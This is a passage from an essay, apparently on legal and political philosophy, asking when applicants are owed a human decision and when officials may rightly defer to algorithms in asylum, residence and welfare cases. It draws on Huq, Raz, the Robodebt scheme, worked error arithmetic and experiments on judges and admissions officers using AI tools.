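But the argument rests on the doubtful assumption that whoever answers for a decision must also have judged the case. A minister can answer for a program, defend its rules and order changes to it, and Leila might prefer that to a reply from a junior official who can't change anything. But a minister who answers for ten thousand refusals has not listened to each applicant. Reciprocity is therefore a good reason for human judgment where the person's own account could matter, as it does in nearly every asylum claim, but it gives little reason to have an official check whether an applicant has paid the fee.

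### Huq's case against the right

Huq examines arguments from accuracy, participation, reason-giving and the distribution of power, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified. In a system with a huge caseload, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, go through their failings and take a dislike to them. He suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find an impersonal program easier to deal with. An asylum applicant who has to describe a sexual assault might feel the same way, or might find it unbearable that nobody was listening.

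The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor's, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Her case seems to make it obvious that everyone in her position should have access to such a person. Huq replies that we should count all the errors a system makes, including those reviewers add. Reviewers may reverse correct decisions, and the people who appeal don't necessarily have the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved.

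Human review could add more errors than it corrects. In an invented example, a program refuses residence permits to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 300 who ask for human review, 40 were wrongly refused and 260 were correctly refused. The reviewers overturn 30 of the wrong refusals and 52 of the correct ones. That leaves 70 wrong refusals and 52 wrong approvals, or 122 errors instead of 100.

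Huq rightly insists that wrong approvals do harm. In a bail case, one could lead to a violent crime. But the total counts all errors equally, and errors in status decisions often differ in seriousness. In the example, review does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is at least 1.74 times as bad as a wrong approval. Returning a refugee to persecution is surely far worse than admitting someone who did not qualify. Huq's argument is stronger for decisions in which the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

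He has two further replies. First, if the law makes a decision depend on a closed list of facts, a person gains little from giving a human being reasons outside that list. Second, if the system lacks information that would improve its decisions, it should be improved for everybody, since correcting cases one at a time may delay that improvement. The first reply would leave the kidney donor without a remedy under a strict six-month rule, though her real complaint might then be about the rule.

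Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the people it rates at a 70 per cent risk of some outcome go on to have that outcome. Huq uses the term more broadly: the system should also avoid relying on flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that these requirements need further work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

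### Where calibration is not available

Huq restricts the proposal in ways that exclude many status decisions. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little historical data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves ethical judgment.

Asylum has all of these problems to some degree. Governments seldom learn whether an applicant they refused was telling the truth, so they have no reliable way to count a tool's mistakes. A system trained on past decisions would learn to predict what officials had decided, including what they got wrong. Checking a fee or a length of residence is different, because someone can establish the correct answer independently.

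Another difficulty is the kind of evidence a statistical tool provides. Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, about a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees depends on what the screen is actually showing. If the owner is wrong, he was just unlucky, but if the friend is wrong, there is a problem with her eyesight. Similarly, learning that most certificates from a town are forged differs from finding a forged stamp on the certificate being checked.

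Huq answers that the difference matters mainly for deterrence, which concerns the state rather than the individual, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict the future. His answer is less persuasive for asylum, where much depends on whether particular things happened to the applicant. Someone who was tortured has good reason to want a finding that responds to her own evidence. Such a finding need not come from a human being, but it does rule out refusing her because most similar applicants were lying.

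### Asylum as a lottery

A right to a human decision is worth less if the result depends on which human being decides. The best-known evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by the American legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. They analysed records from all four levels of the US asylum system, including about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. To separate the judge's influence from the merits of the claims, they compared judges who sat in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Results also varied by location, with Chinese applicants succeeding 7 per cent of the time in Atlanta and 47 per cent nationally.

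Claims from one country in one court are unlikely to differ this much in quality between judges' caseloads, although these figures do not show which judges were right. Sentencing has a similar problem. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. According to Huq, the differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. He cites Crystal Yang (2014), who found that a defendant could receive six months more just for being assigned a harsh judge.

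It would be hard to tell the Colombian applicant whose file went to the wrong judge that a human being's arbitrary refusal respects autonomy more than a machine's consistent one. People have no more say before a judge whose mind is made up than they have over a fixed risk score. But disagreement between judges does not prove inattention, because two conscientious judges can listen to the same testimony and differ about whether to believe it.

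With a consistent program, an applicant's outcome doesn't depend on which judge they get. Applicants can also challenge the program's rule together, so one successful case may help thousands of people, whereas an appeal against one harsh judge usually changes a single decision. But a program that takes no account of what applicants say has the same defect as the inattentive judge, and the defect affects everyone. The automated refusal is preferable only if people can find out the rule and get it changed.

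Bad judges do not automatically justify using machines, either. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise arguments that machines would be an improvement because human decision-making is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A government troubled by the Miami figures could also give its judges more time and training, or have a second judge review cases where the first is far out of line with colleagues.

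### People fitted to a calculation

Two disputes over welfare benefits show what can go wrong when a government simplifies the facts of people's lives so that a computer can process them. Neither dispute concerned legal status, and in both the harm came from a rule that people had written rather than from a machine's judgment.

The English case, *Johnson* (2020), was about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. As Sales recounts, the regulations counted whatever pay a claimant received within each monthly assessment period, regardless of when they had done the work. This causes a problem if, for example, a claimant's period ends on the 29th and her employer pays her on the 30th. When the 30th falls on a Sunday, the employer pays her on Friday the 28th, so she receives two salaries in one period. The program treats her as having earned double that month and cuts her benefit,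 although her job and salary have not changed.

The government defended the rule by arguing that an automated calculation covering many millions of claimants needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal held that the rule was irrational, meaning that no reasonable decision-maker could have justified it. The judges objected to the considerable hardship it caused and to its effect on claimants' choices about work. Sales concludes that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency ahead of the rights of individual claimants. But these claimants needed a better way of counting pay, which a program could also have applied.

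Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was far larger, sought to recover supposed overpayments of welfare on the false assumption that people had earned their income evenly over time. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over the year as A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden income while on benefits. A residence rule that used average yearly spending to infer someone's presence in the country would produce similar errors. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,900 each.

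Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, blames failures of governance, design, ethics and legality rather than automation itself, which had long helped Australian welfare staff avoid serious errors. Justice Murphy, who approved a class action settlement, called the affair a "shameful chapter" and said that its failings should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister. Individual complaints brought little help, since outside tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors, which supports Huq's preference for repairing whole systems. But Carney also describes a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained variations in income and let students correct wrong information immediately. Such conversations would have exposed the averaging error early if the officers had been free to act on what they heard.

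Officials can judge people by a formula without any software. Australia's disability pension once depended on whether the individual applicant was 85 per cent incapacitated for work. According to Carney, the question became in the 1990s whether people with that class of impairment could in theory do any job anywhere in the country, and applicants needed a minimum score from a table. Far fewer people qualified after these and related changes. Human assessors still handled the claims, but the new test gave them little reason to ask about each applicant's own circumstances.

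### The affected person at the centre

If human assessors can be as unresponsive to a person's circumstances as a program, guaranteeing that a human decides may protect the wrong thing. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related criticism of research on human oversight, which mostly focuses on whether the professional using an AI system still exercises sound judgment. In Ji's view, it matters more whether the affected person can still understand the decision, challenge it and help to change it.

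Most of Ji's paper is about the choices people make for themselves, such as a career. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean making a decision that transforms a life, cannot be undone and leaves someone aware of the life they gave up. Ji argues that AI can create an illusion of opting, in which people seem to choose freely although a system has already determined which futures look realistic. People may also drift into a future by following one recommendation after another. A migrant might accept an online portal's suggestion of a temporary work permit and discover years later that another application would have led to permanent residence. Ji expects this to harm disadvantaged people most, because they have fewer trusted guides and less room for error.

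The argument needs adjustment before it applies to status decisions. Applicants cannot have unlimited power to reshape a decision, because they have an obvious interest in the result and other people have interests too. But they can reasonably expect to correct the facts and to argue that the official is asking the wrong question. Ji notes that work on recourse, which studies how people can reverse an unfavourable automated decision, usually takes the system's target for granted. Leila might learn from it how to raise her credibility score, but not how to object that a gap in her employer's payroll is no evidence of her credibility either way.

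Even with the affected person at the centre, an official is needed, because someone must have the power to act when an objection is sound. Ji also wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them regain options they lost through bad guidance. For a wrongly refused applicant, this could mean reopening the case and counting the lost years towards permanent residence. An official who only signs the refusal gives Leila none of this. She would be better off with an automated letter that listed the missing months and put her in touch with someone who could withdraw the refusal.

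## When may an official rightly defer to an algorithm?

An official with the power to withdraw Leila's refusal still has to decide how far to trust the tool that recommended it. Here, respect for the official's personal autonomy must be kept separate from the discretion that comes with the job. Officials have a personal interest in directing their own working lives. They may find it dull or degrading to approve a machine's answers all day, and one who objects to the policy can ask for a transfer or resign. But the judgment they exercise on an applicant's file belongs to the office, and they exercise it on the public's behalf. An official who would enjoy the job more without the tool has no right to set it aside for that reason if applicants would then suffer more mistakes.

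### What an official's autonomy is for

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is about the people who make decisions with AI rather than the people those decisions affect. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself within a particular field of skill, which someone can lose at work while keeping it everywhere else. This autonomy consists of skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authenticity in the values behind those judgments. These two parts resemble Christman's conditions for autonomy in general.

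The requirement of competence applies to officials almost unchanged, because applicants depend on it. AI systems can undermine an official's competence because they seldom show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan and pause the machine. An asylum official has no comparable sign that a tool trained mostly on claims from one country is unreliable for claims from another, and so can't tell when to stop relying on it.

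Another, slower threat is that officials lose the skills they leave to software. Buijsman and colleagues cite research that found that, among auditors with similar levels of experience, those who had mainly used audit-support software were less able to do audit tasks. They accept that some losses of this kind are harmless, such as the decline of mental arithmetic since the calculator. Applicants likewise don't need an official who can count days of residence by hand, but they do need one who knows how to interview a frightened person.

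Authenticity applies less well here. The concern is that a system can change people's values without their noticing. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about social media with the help of an assistant that was biased for or against it, and their opinions tended to shift in the same direction. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if they can become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are.

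Whether a decision fits an official's own character is the wrong standard for judging it. An official who sincerely despises applicants from a certain region should still keep that out of the decision. But it matters just as much that officials are aware of what influences their judgment. After reading an algorithm's recommendations to refuse applicants for two years, an official may have become more suspicious than the law allows, and needs to be able to notice this and correct for it by the law's standards.

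Following a tool does not automatically betray an official's independence, since a competent person sometimes exercises judgment by choosing whom to believe.

### Following a better judge

Joseph Raz, whose example of the man in the pit appeared earlier, also wrote the best-known modern theory of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people who follow it.

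*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains the theory through the example of a yacht club's board, which bans inflatable toys from the marina. Under the "normal justification thesis", the board has authority over members if following its rules helps them conform better to the reasons that already apply to them, such as their interest in a well-run club, than working things out themselves would. The independence condition limits this authority to matters on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Under the dependence thesis, the board should base its rules mainly on reasons that members already have. Under the pre-emption thesis, the rule replaces those reasons, so a member does not weigh the ban against her own views on inflatable toys, just as the parties to a lawsuit don't reargue it after the judgment.

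One argument for letting an algorithm's output replace an official's own reasons is that the algorithm has a better track record. Suppose a tool compares 1,000 faces with passport photographs and is right 98 per cent of the time, while an official is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 116 faces, and the tool will be right about 98 of those. An official who follows his own judgement in some of these disagreements, without any way to tell which ones he has right, will do worse than one who always follows the tool.

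Raz's theory must be adjusted somewhat before it applies to an algorithm. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, separates theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. A tool that recommends refusing asylum is at most a theoretical authority. Any duty the official has to follow it comes from the ministry or the legislature. Unlike the yacht owner's reasons, the official's come from refugee law rather than personal interests. Raz's test therefore becomes whether following the tool helps the official recognise refugees and refuse other applicants more accurately.

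Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can. This requirement is demanding for an official, because even an excellent tool might not deserve deference yet if nobody independent of the supplier has tested it.

Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, he objects that the test gives no grounds for calling a rational, expert dictator illegitimate. Similarly, a tool's accuracy may give an official good reason to believe its output, but it does not entitle the company that built the tool to decide who may live in the country.

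### Taking advice as evidence

Other philosophers treat an expert's opinion as weighty evidence to consider alongside one's own reasons, not as a replacement for them, however good the expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a version of this view for AI systems that have proven more reliable than their users. He thinks pre-emption, where the verdict replaces one's own reasons, is riskier with software than with human experts. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that it has already taken their doubts into account. And if the system gives no reasons for its verdict, users who set aside their own reasons have none left.

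Lange would have users withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user defers, so in ordinary cases followers of Lange and Raz would accept the same output. *Against Deference to Authority* recommends something similar for citizens and the state, arguing that an automatic but defeasible habit of obedience is likely to lead to better outcomes than excluding one's own reasons. The practical difference from Raz is that officials must keep reading the file, because they may have to withdraw their deference.

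Suppose Daniel, a journalist, says that soldiers held him for nine days in March. A tool finds that he said April in his first interview and recommends refusing him asylum. An official who treats the tool as an authority in Raz's sense sets aside her own impression that Daniel was honest. Doing so could improve her decision, since her impression may depend a good deal on his confident manner.

An official who treats the recommendation as evidence weighs it against the interview, but she can easily weigh it wrongly. If she had already noticed the conflicting months, the recommendation adds no new information, and she counts the same discrepancy twice if she takes it as confirmation. She can avoid this only if she knows what the recommendation is based on.

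Suppose she finds out that the first interpreter made a mistake converting the date from another calendar. Lange would let her enter this information into the system and run it again, or weigh it herself. A follower of Raz should also reopen the question, because she no longer has any reason to think that following the tool would bring her closer to the truth about Daniel.

The recommendation also combines answers to several questions. To refuse Daniel, someone has to decide whether soldiers detained him, whether that amounted to persecution, whether he would be in danger now, and how much doubt the law allows. An official could rightly defer to a tool on one of these questions but not on the others.

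### Conditions for deference

Both theories support deference only under certain conditions. The question should be one of fact, with an answer that does not depend on who decides it, because otherwise there is nothing for the tool to be reliable about. The tool should have a known record on this kind of case, and a better one than the official's. The official should have looked for relevant information that the tool lacks and found none. Lastly, the law must permit reliance, which is where Raz's independence condition applies: a legislature may want a person to decide something even if a machine would be right more often. (Public law also restricts how far officials may commit themselves in advance to a fixed policy.)

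An algorithm with a good overall record can still have faults that an official would spot in a single file. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) discusses a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for disabled adults. Recording that someone had an additional neurological impairment reduced their budget by $8,095, and recording that they needed help with eating reduced it by $5,715. Any human assessor would have expected both to raise it. An official who noticed this would have had reason to stop deferring to the formula in every case, not just that one.

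Checking whether a passport is genuine can meet all the conditions. Examiners can test a scanner on thousands of passports known to be genuine or forged, and count its mistakes. The official might still know something relevant, such as that the issuing country changed its design last month. Without such information, an official who prefers her own eye to a well-tested scanner is being vain. But she should defer only on whether the passport is genuine, because the scan doesn't settle the rest of the claim.

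Credibility is also partly a question of fact, since soldiers either held Daniel or did not. But an algorithm's track record on credibility is hard to establish, because governments rarely learn which refused applicants were telling the truth. The information condition is also harder to meet, because the explanation for a discrepancy often comes out only when someone asks about it.

Even an accurate figure may measure the wrong thing. Smuha describes a case about subsidiary protection, which European law gives to some people who are not refugees but would face serious harm, for instance from indiscriminate violence in a war. An authority had rejected an application based only on the ratio of casualties to population in the area. The EU's Court of Justice cautioned against this test because it could deny protection to people who need it. The case did not involve an algorithm. An official could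 reasonably defer to a careful count of casualties, but would still have to judge whether the applicant faced a serious and individual threat.

Some legal terms leave more to interpretation. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it, and Smuha notes that the legislature kept the phrase broad to cover situations it had not foreseen. A programmer has to choose in advance which circumstances count. With a language model, nobody has to make that choice in advance, as the kidney donor's case showed, but an official who simply adopts the model's interpretation lets it make a choice that the law gave to her.

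A measure is proportionate if it harms someone no more than its purpose can justify. Indiana planned in 2006 to automate eligibility checks for welfare, and the system treated a missed call from a caseworker as a refusal to cooperate, so people lost their benefits. The system may have recorded the missed calls correctly, but it gave them too much weight, and better phone records would not have fixed that. A removal case raises the same problem when a tool correctly reports that a man overstayed by six weeks and someone must decide whether this outweighs his daughter's need for him.

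Requests for mercy meet the conditions for deference least well. Someone who requests mercy is asking for an exception to the rules, so a tool that predicts how the rules apply does not address whether to make one. Software can help by assembling medical letters and records of how long the person has lived in the country. But if the official adopts its recommendation without considering that evidence, no person has decided the request.

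### When overrides help

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant meets a residence requirement, and gets 50 of them wrong. Officials override it in 60 cases, correcting 20 wrong answers and replacing 40 right answers with wrong ones. Their overrides raise the number of errors from 50 to 70.

If officials override the tool *n* times and a proportion *p* of those overrides are right, they remove *pn* errors and add (1 − *p*)*n*. The total number of errors changes by (1 − 2*p*)*n*, so it falls only if more than half of the overrides are right. For an official with a particular file, this means overriding the tool only if it is more likely to be wrong than right about that file.

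The officials in the example were more than six times as good as chance at finding the tool's mistakes, since it was wrong in 5 per cent of all cases but in a third of those they overrode. They still did harm, because they had to be right in half of their overrides just to break even, which is ten times as good as chance. Against a tool that was wrong in a fifth of all cases, two and a half times as good as chance would have been enough. An official therefore needs to know more before overriding a more accurate tool.

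In studies that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who saw the popular kinds of AI explanation became no better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones. Buijsman and colleagues are more hopeful about warnings that a case is unlike those the system learned from, though they admit that evidence is still lacking. Such a warning can help an official choose which cases to investigate, but not how to decide them. Suppose it marks 80 of the 1,000 cases, and 30 of the tool's 50 errors are among them. An official who reversed all 80 would correct 30 errors and create 50. If she investigated them instead and got 72 right, 8 errors would remain in the marked cases, and the total across all cases would fall from 50 to 28.

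The rule of one half also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose that wrongly refusing a refugee is four times as bad as accepting someone who does not qualify. Overriding a recommendation to refuse then does more good than harm if the official is right more than one time in five, while overriding a recommendation to accept requires being right more than four times in five. The official would therefore need much less evidence to override the tool in the applicant's favour than to override it against the applicant.

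### What the wrongly refused are owed

Suppose every error in the first example was a wrongful refusal. If the ministry forbids overrides, it wrongly refuses 50 people. If it allows them, officials correct 20 of those refusals but wrongly refuse 40 other people whom the tool would have accepted, for a total of 70. The ministry therefore has a good reason to forbid overrides, but that reason doesn't justify the refusal to any of the 50 people wrongly refused under that policy.

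Under a ban on overrides, each of the 20 is refused even though the evidence in her favour is on file and an official would have acted on it if the ministry had allowed it. Telling her that overrides do more harm than good on average explains the policy but not why she was refused. If overrides are allowed, each of the 40 has a complaint against the official who rejected the algorithm's correct answer. If he rejected it because a stamp looked altered, he made an honest mistake, and she can try to prove him wrong. If he rejected it because he disliked her story, he also wronged her by deciding on that basis, and would have done so even if his decision had been correct.

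Applicants who did not know which group they would be in might well choose a policy with 50 wrongful refusals over one with 70. This reasoning, which is the kind Rawls used, gives deference some support. But applicants would have little reason to make those 50 refusals final if a later check could correct some of them without creating as many new errors. Like Leila, anyone refused under either policy therefore needs to know the actual ground for the refusal and to have access to someone with the power to reverse it. If the refusal was wrong, the state owes that person the status and whatever it can restore of what they lost in the meantime.

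### Who answers for the result

All of this assumes that somebody admits to having made the decision. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a way to avoid admitting it, which they call agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When colleagues complain, she replies that the committee decided.

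Under this definition, a person launders their agency when five conditions are met. They are morally responsible for some matter. They ensure that another person, a process or a machine helps cause the outcome. They credit it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures how much they themselves caused. As a result, they fail to account properly for what they were responsible for.

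A minister who wanted fewer refugees could have the supplier set a tool to recommend refusal in every doubtful case, then tell parliament that an objective system had exposed more false claims. An official does the same on a smaller scale by writing to Daniel that "the system" did not accept his account.

Delegation can be honest. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second department head who expects the same vote but appoints the committee because she believes in democratic government. She has to answer only for appointing the committee, and she can give her reason for doing so. Similarly, an official who relies on a passport scanner can say why she trusted it and what she checked. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) applies a similar standard to whole institutions. It argues that carefully designed systems can support the moral agency of individual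 bureaucrats without moving it to other organisations, and that democratic legitimacy depends on every human agent being answerable to elected officials.

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that the nearest human operator can get the blame for what the system did, even though they had little control over it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

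Rubel and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had a relevant duty, helped to cause the outcome and had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information. An official who has four minutes for each file and signs the decision has the duty and is one of the causes. But if the tool showed her a recommendation without the reasons for it, she may have lacked the information, and then a good part of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process.

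Employers can make this worse by punishing people who disagree with the algorithm. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution. An asylum official whose manager questions every override has a milder version of the same problem. She must explain herself each time she departs from the tool, but may still take the blame when she follows it and it is wrong.

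In the same case, the minister can say that a neutral system made the recommendation and the supplier can say that a human being made the decision, even though the official had no real chance to make one. Officials should answer for the attention they gave to a file, including any warning they ignored, and the ministry for the tool, its settings and the time it gave officials to decide.

### If the tool is better than the official

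As systems improve, insisting on human judgment may come to harm the people it is supposed to protect. In the override example, officials turn 50 errors into 70. Applicants suffer the extra 20, and few of them would regard this as a sign of respect. Anyone who replies that people deserve a human decision anyway is asking refugees to accept those extra errors for the sake of a principle that many of them might not share.

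This objection succeeds for questions that meet the conditions. If a scanner detects forged passports better than any official, officials should follow it, and a ministry that lets them overrule it on a hunch treats applicants badly. Its staff will lose the skill of examining passports by eye, but that loss doesn't justify detaining a man because someone mistook his genuine passport for a forgery.

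Whether an official may rightly defer to an algorithm also depends on how they do it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which users who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. This is evidence against deferring without scrutiny, but it doesn't show what would happen with a tool that was nearly always right.

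An official and a tool can also both assess a case. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening that Buijsman and colleagues describe, one radiologist and an AI system assessed each patient separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could send her for further tests. Screening became more sensitive and took much less work. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that people should have their own tasks instead of correcting a machine's answers. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), they add that the role given to a system matters even when it reports how uncertain it is. An asylum ministry could likewise have an official and a tool assess each claim separately, and examine it more closely whenever they disagreed. But the hospital could find out which patients had cancer through further tests, and the ministry has no equivalent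 test for whether soldiers held Daniel in March.

Without a reliable record of which accounts were true, nobody can show that a tool judges credibility better than officials do. This is the main limit of the objection that officials should defer to a more accurate tool. Better models may reduce the difficulty, for example by finding records that confirm or refute an account years later, but they do not remove it. If researchers used such records to show that a tool judged certain claims more accurately than officials, the case for deferring to it on those claims would be strong, and the law might have to change to allow it. A minister would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and officials would still have to hear requests for mercy.

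Someone would also need to notice if the tool got worse, perhaps because a new war had changed who was applying and why. Asylum officials who never decided a claim without the tool would, after some years, be unable to tell whether it was still better than they were. Pilots, similarly, have to train regularly to keep up their skills, although automation does much of their flying.

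## How often do officials defer, and to what?

How often officials defer to algorithms varies. Researchers have found people ignoring good advice, following bad advice, and departing from advice in ways that mainly disadvantage one group.

An official defers to a tool by adopting its output in place of their own judgment, so agreement alone does not show deference. An official who reads Daniel's asylum file, finds his account inconsistent and then sees a recommendation to refuse him has agreed with the tool without deferring to it. To detect deference, researchers need to know what the official would have decided with different advice or none. The best method is to vary the advice at random across similar cases and compare the decisions.

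### What an override rate can hide

Few ministries run experiments like this, but any ministry can count overrides. Officials who rarely override a tool may appear to sign whatever it recommends. Suppose four immigration offices each receive 1,000 recommendations on whether to detain someone, and officials in each office override 20 of them, or 2 per cent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

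| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors that the file would reveal | Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that create an error | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| East | 200 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 184 |
| South | 200 | 180 | 18 | 2 | 184 |
| West | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

In North, the tool is nearly always right, and officials catch every error that the file would reveal. East's officials read their files just as well but make 46 times as many wrong decisions, because they have a bad tool and no evidence to correct it. Only South's officials show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. They let through 162 errors that they could have found in the file.

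Suppose that all 20 overrides in West replace a correct recommendation to release someone, and that all 20 people come from the same country. The officials there would then be accepting the tool's advice unless it favours people they distrust, which is a form of selective adherence.

A ministry could tell these offices apart only if it knew how many recommendations were wrong and what the files contained. It can learn something about the people it releases, because some of them fail to report. But people in detention cannot show that they would have reported, so wrongful detentions mostly go undetected.

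A low override rate can also be appropriate, when the system's answers are legally correct. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a GPT model to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had carried out with professional judges. The model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while the judges did so only 52 per cent of the time. The paper did not study advice, but a judge who had copied the model's answers would have had an override rate of zero and made no mistakes. Some questions in status decisions also have a definite legal answer, such as whether an absence exceeds a six-month limit.

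### Judges with a language model

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment on what judges do when they can ask a language model for anything they like. It randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and six lectures on using it in judicial work. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third, of 182, took only the general course. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open and check.

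Judges who had the specific training sent about 212 prompts each, and those who had the assistant and the general course sent about 25. In nearly 60 per cent of all prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked the assistant to write, edit or format something they had already decided. In another fifth, they gave the assistant a substantive part of the job, for instance by asking which decision was right or having it write an order with little guidance.

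Judges delegated substantive work in a much smaller share of cases than of prompts. Each judge decided about 115 cases a month on average, or more than 1,000 in forty weeks. In that time, a typical judge with the specific training sent a little over 200 prompts. If a fifth of those prompts delegated substantive work, and each concerned a different case, the judge delegated in roughly one case in 25. These figures are averages, so some judges may have delegated far more often.

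Courts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had received the assistant and the specific training, the estimated increase was 6.3 per cent. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly, and the written opinions seemed no worse. But Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether judges followed wrong advice, and appeals are only an indirect sign of it. A losing party may not notice an error or may be unable to afford a challenge, and higher courts can take years to reverse a decision.

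The specific training made judges more likely to use JudgeGPT to improve text and summarise, and less likely to ask it open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as a move towards safer tasks. In an asylum appeal, though, a summary is also risky because the judge may not notice what it omits.

In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of judges without access to JudgeGPT said they often used generative AI. A court or ministry that has never bought a generative AI tool may still have officials who consult one, and it will have no record of what they asked.

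### When chance picks the score

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a narrower question, whether it matters which score an expert sees. The experts were admissions officers at a selective American university. Deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individuals. One learned from a single year of past admissions and the other from two. Each sorted applicants into ten bands by predicted chance of admission. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, a random draw determined which model's band the officers saw.

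The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, or 73 per cent. For these applicants, Lee and colleagues measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

Here Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if not, H is the higher of the two scores, L is the lower, and E denotes the average. A value of zero would mean that seeing the higher score made no difference on average. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.29 percentage points when it came from the one-year model and by 0.56 points when it came from the two-year model. Each case occurred about half the time, so the overall estimate was 0.42 points. With a standard error of 0.33, an effect of this size could easily be due to chance.

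Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of 0.42 percentage points would improve an applicant's chances by about a tenth. The data are also compatible with an effect of one percentage point, or about a quarter. The experiment rules out a large effect in absolute terms, but some applicants may still have lost a place because of which model happened to be used.

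Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, and Lee and colleagues take this to show that the scores mattered to the officers. This is weak evidence, because the models were trained to predict admissions, so higher-scoring applicants would have been admitted more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have given them weight but discounted small differences, and the study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show how having a score affected decisions, since the officers saw one for every applicant.

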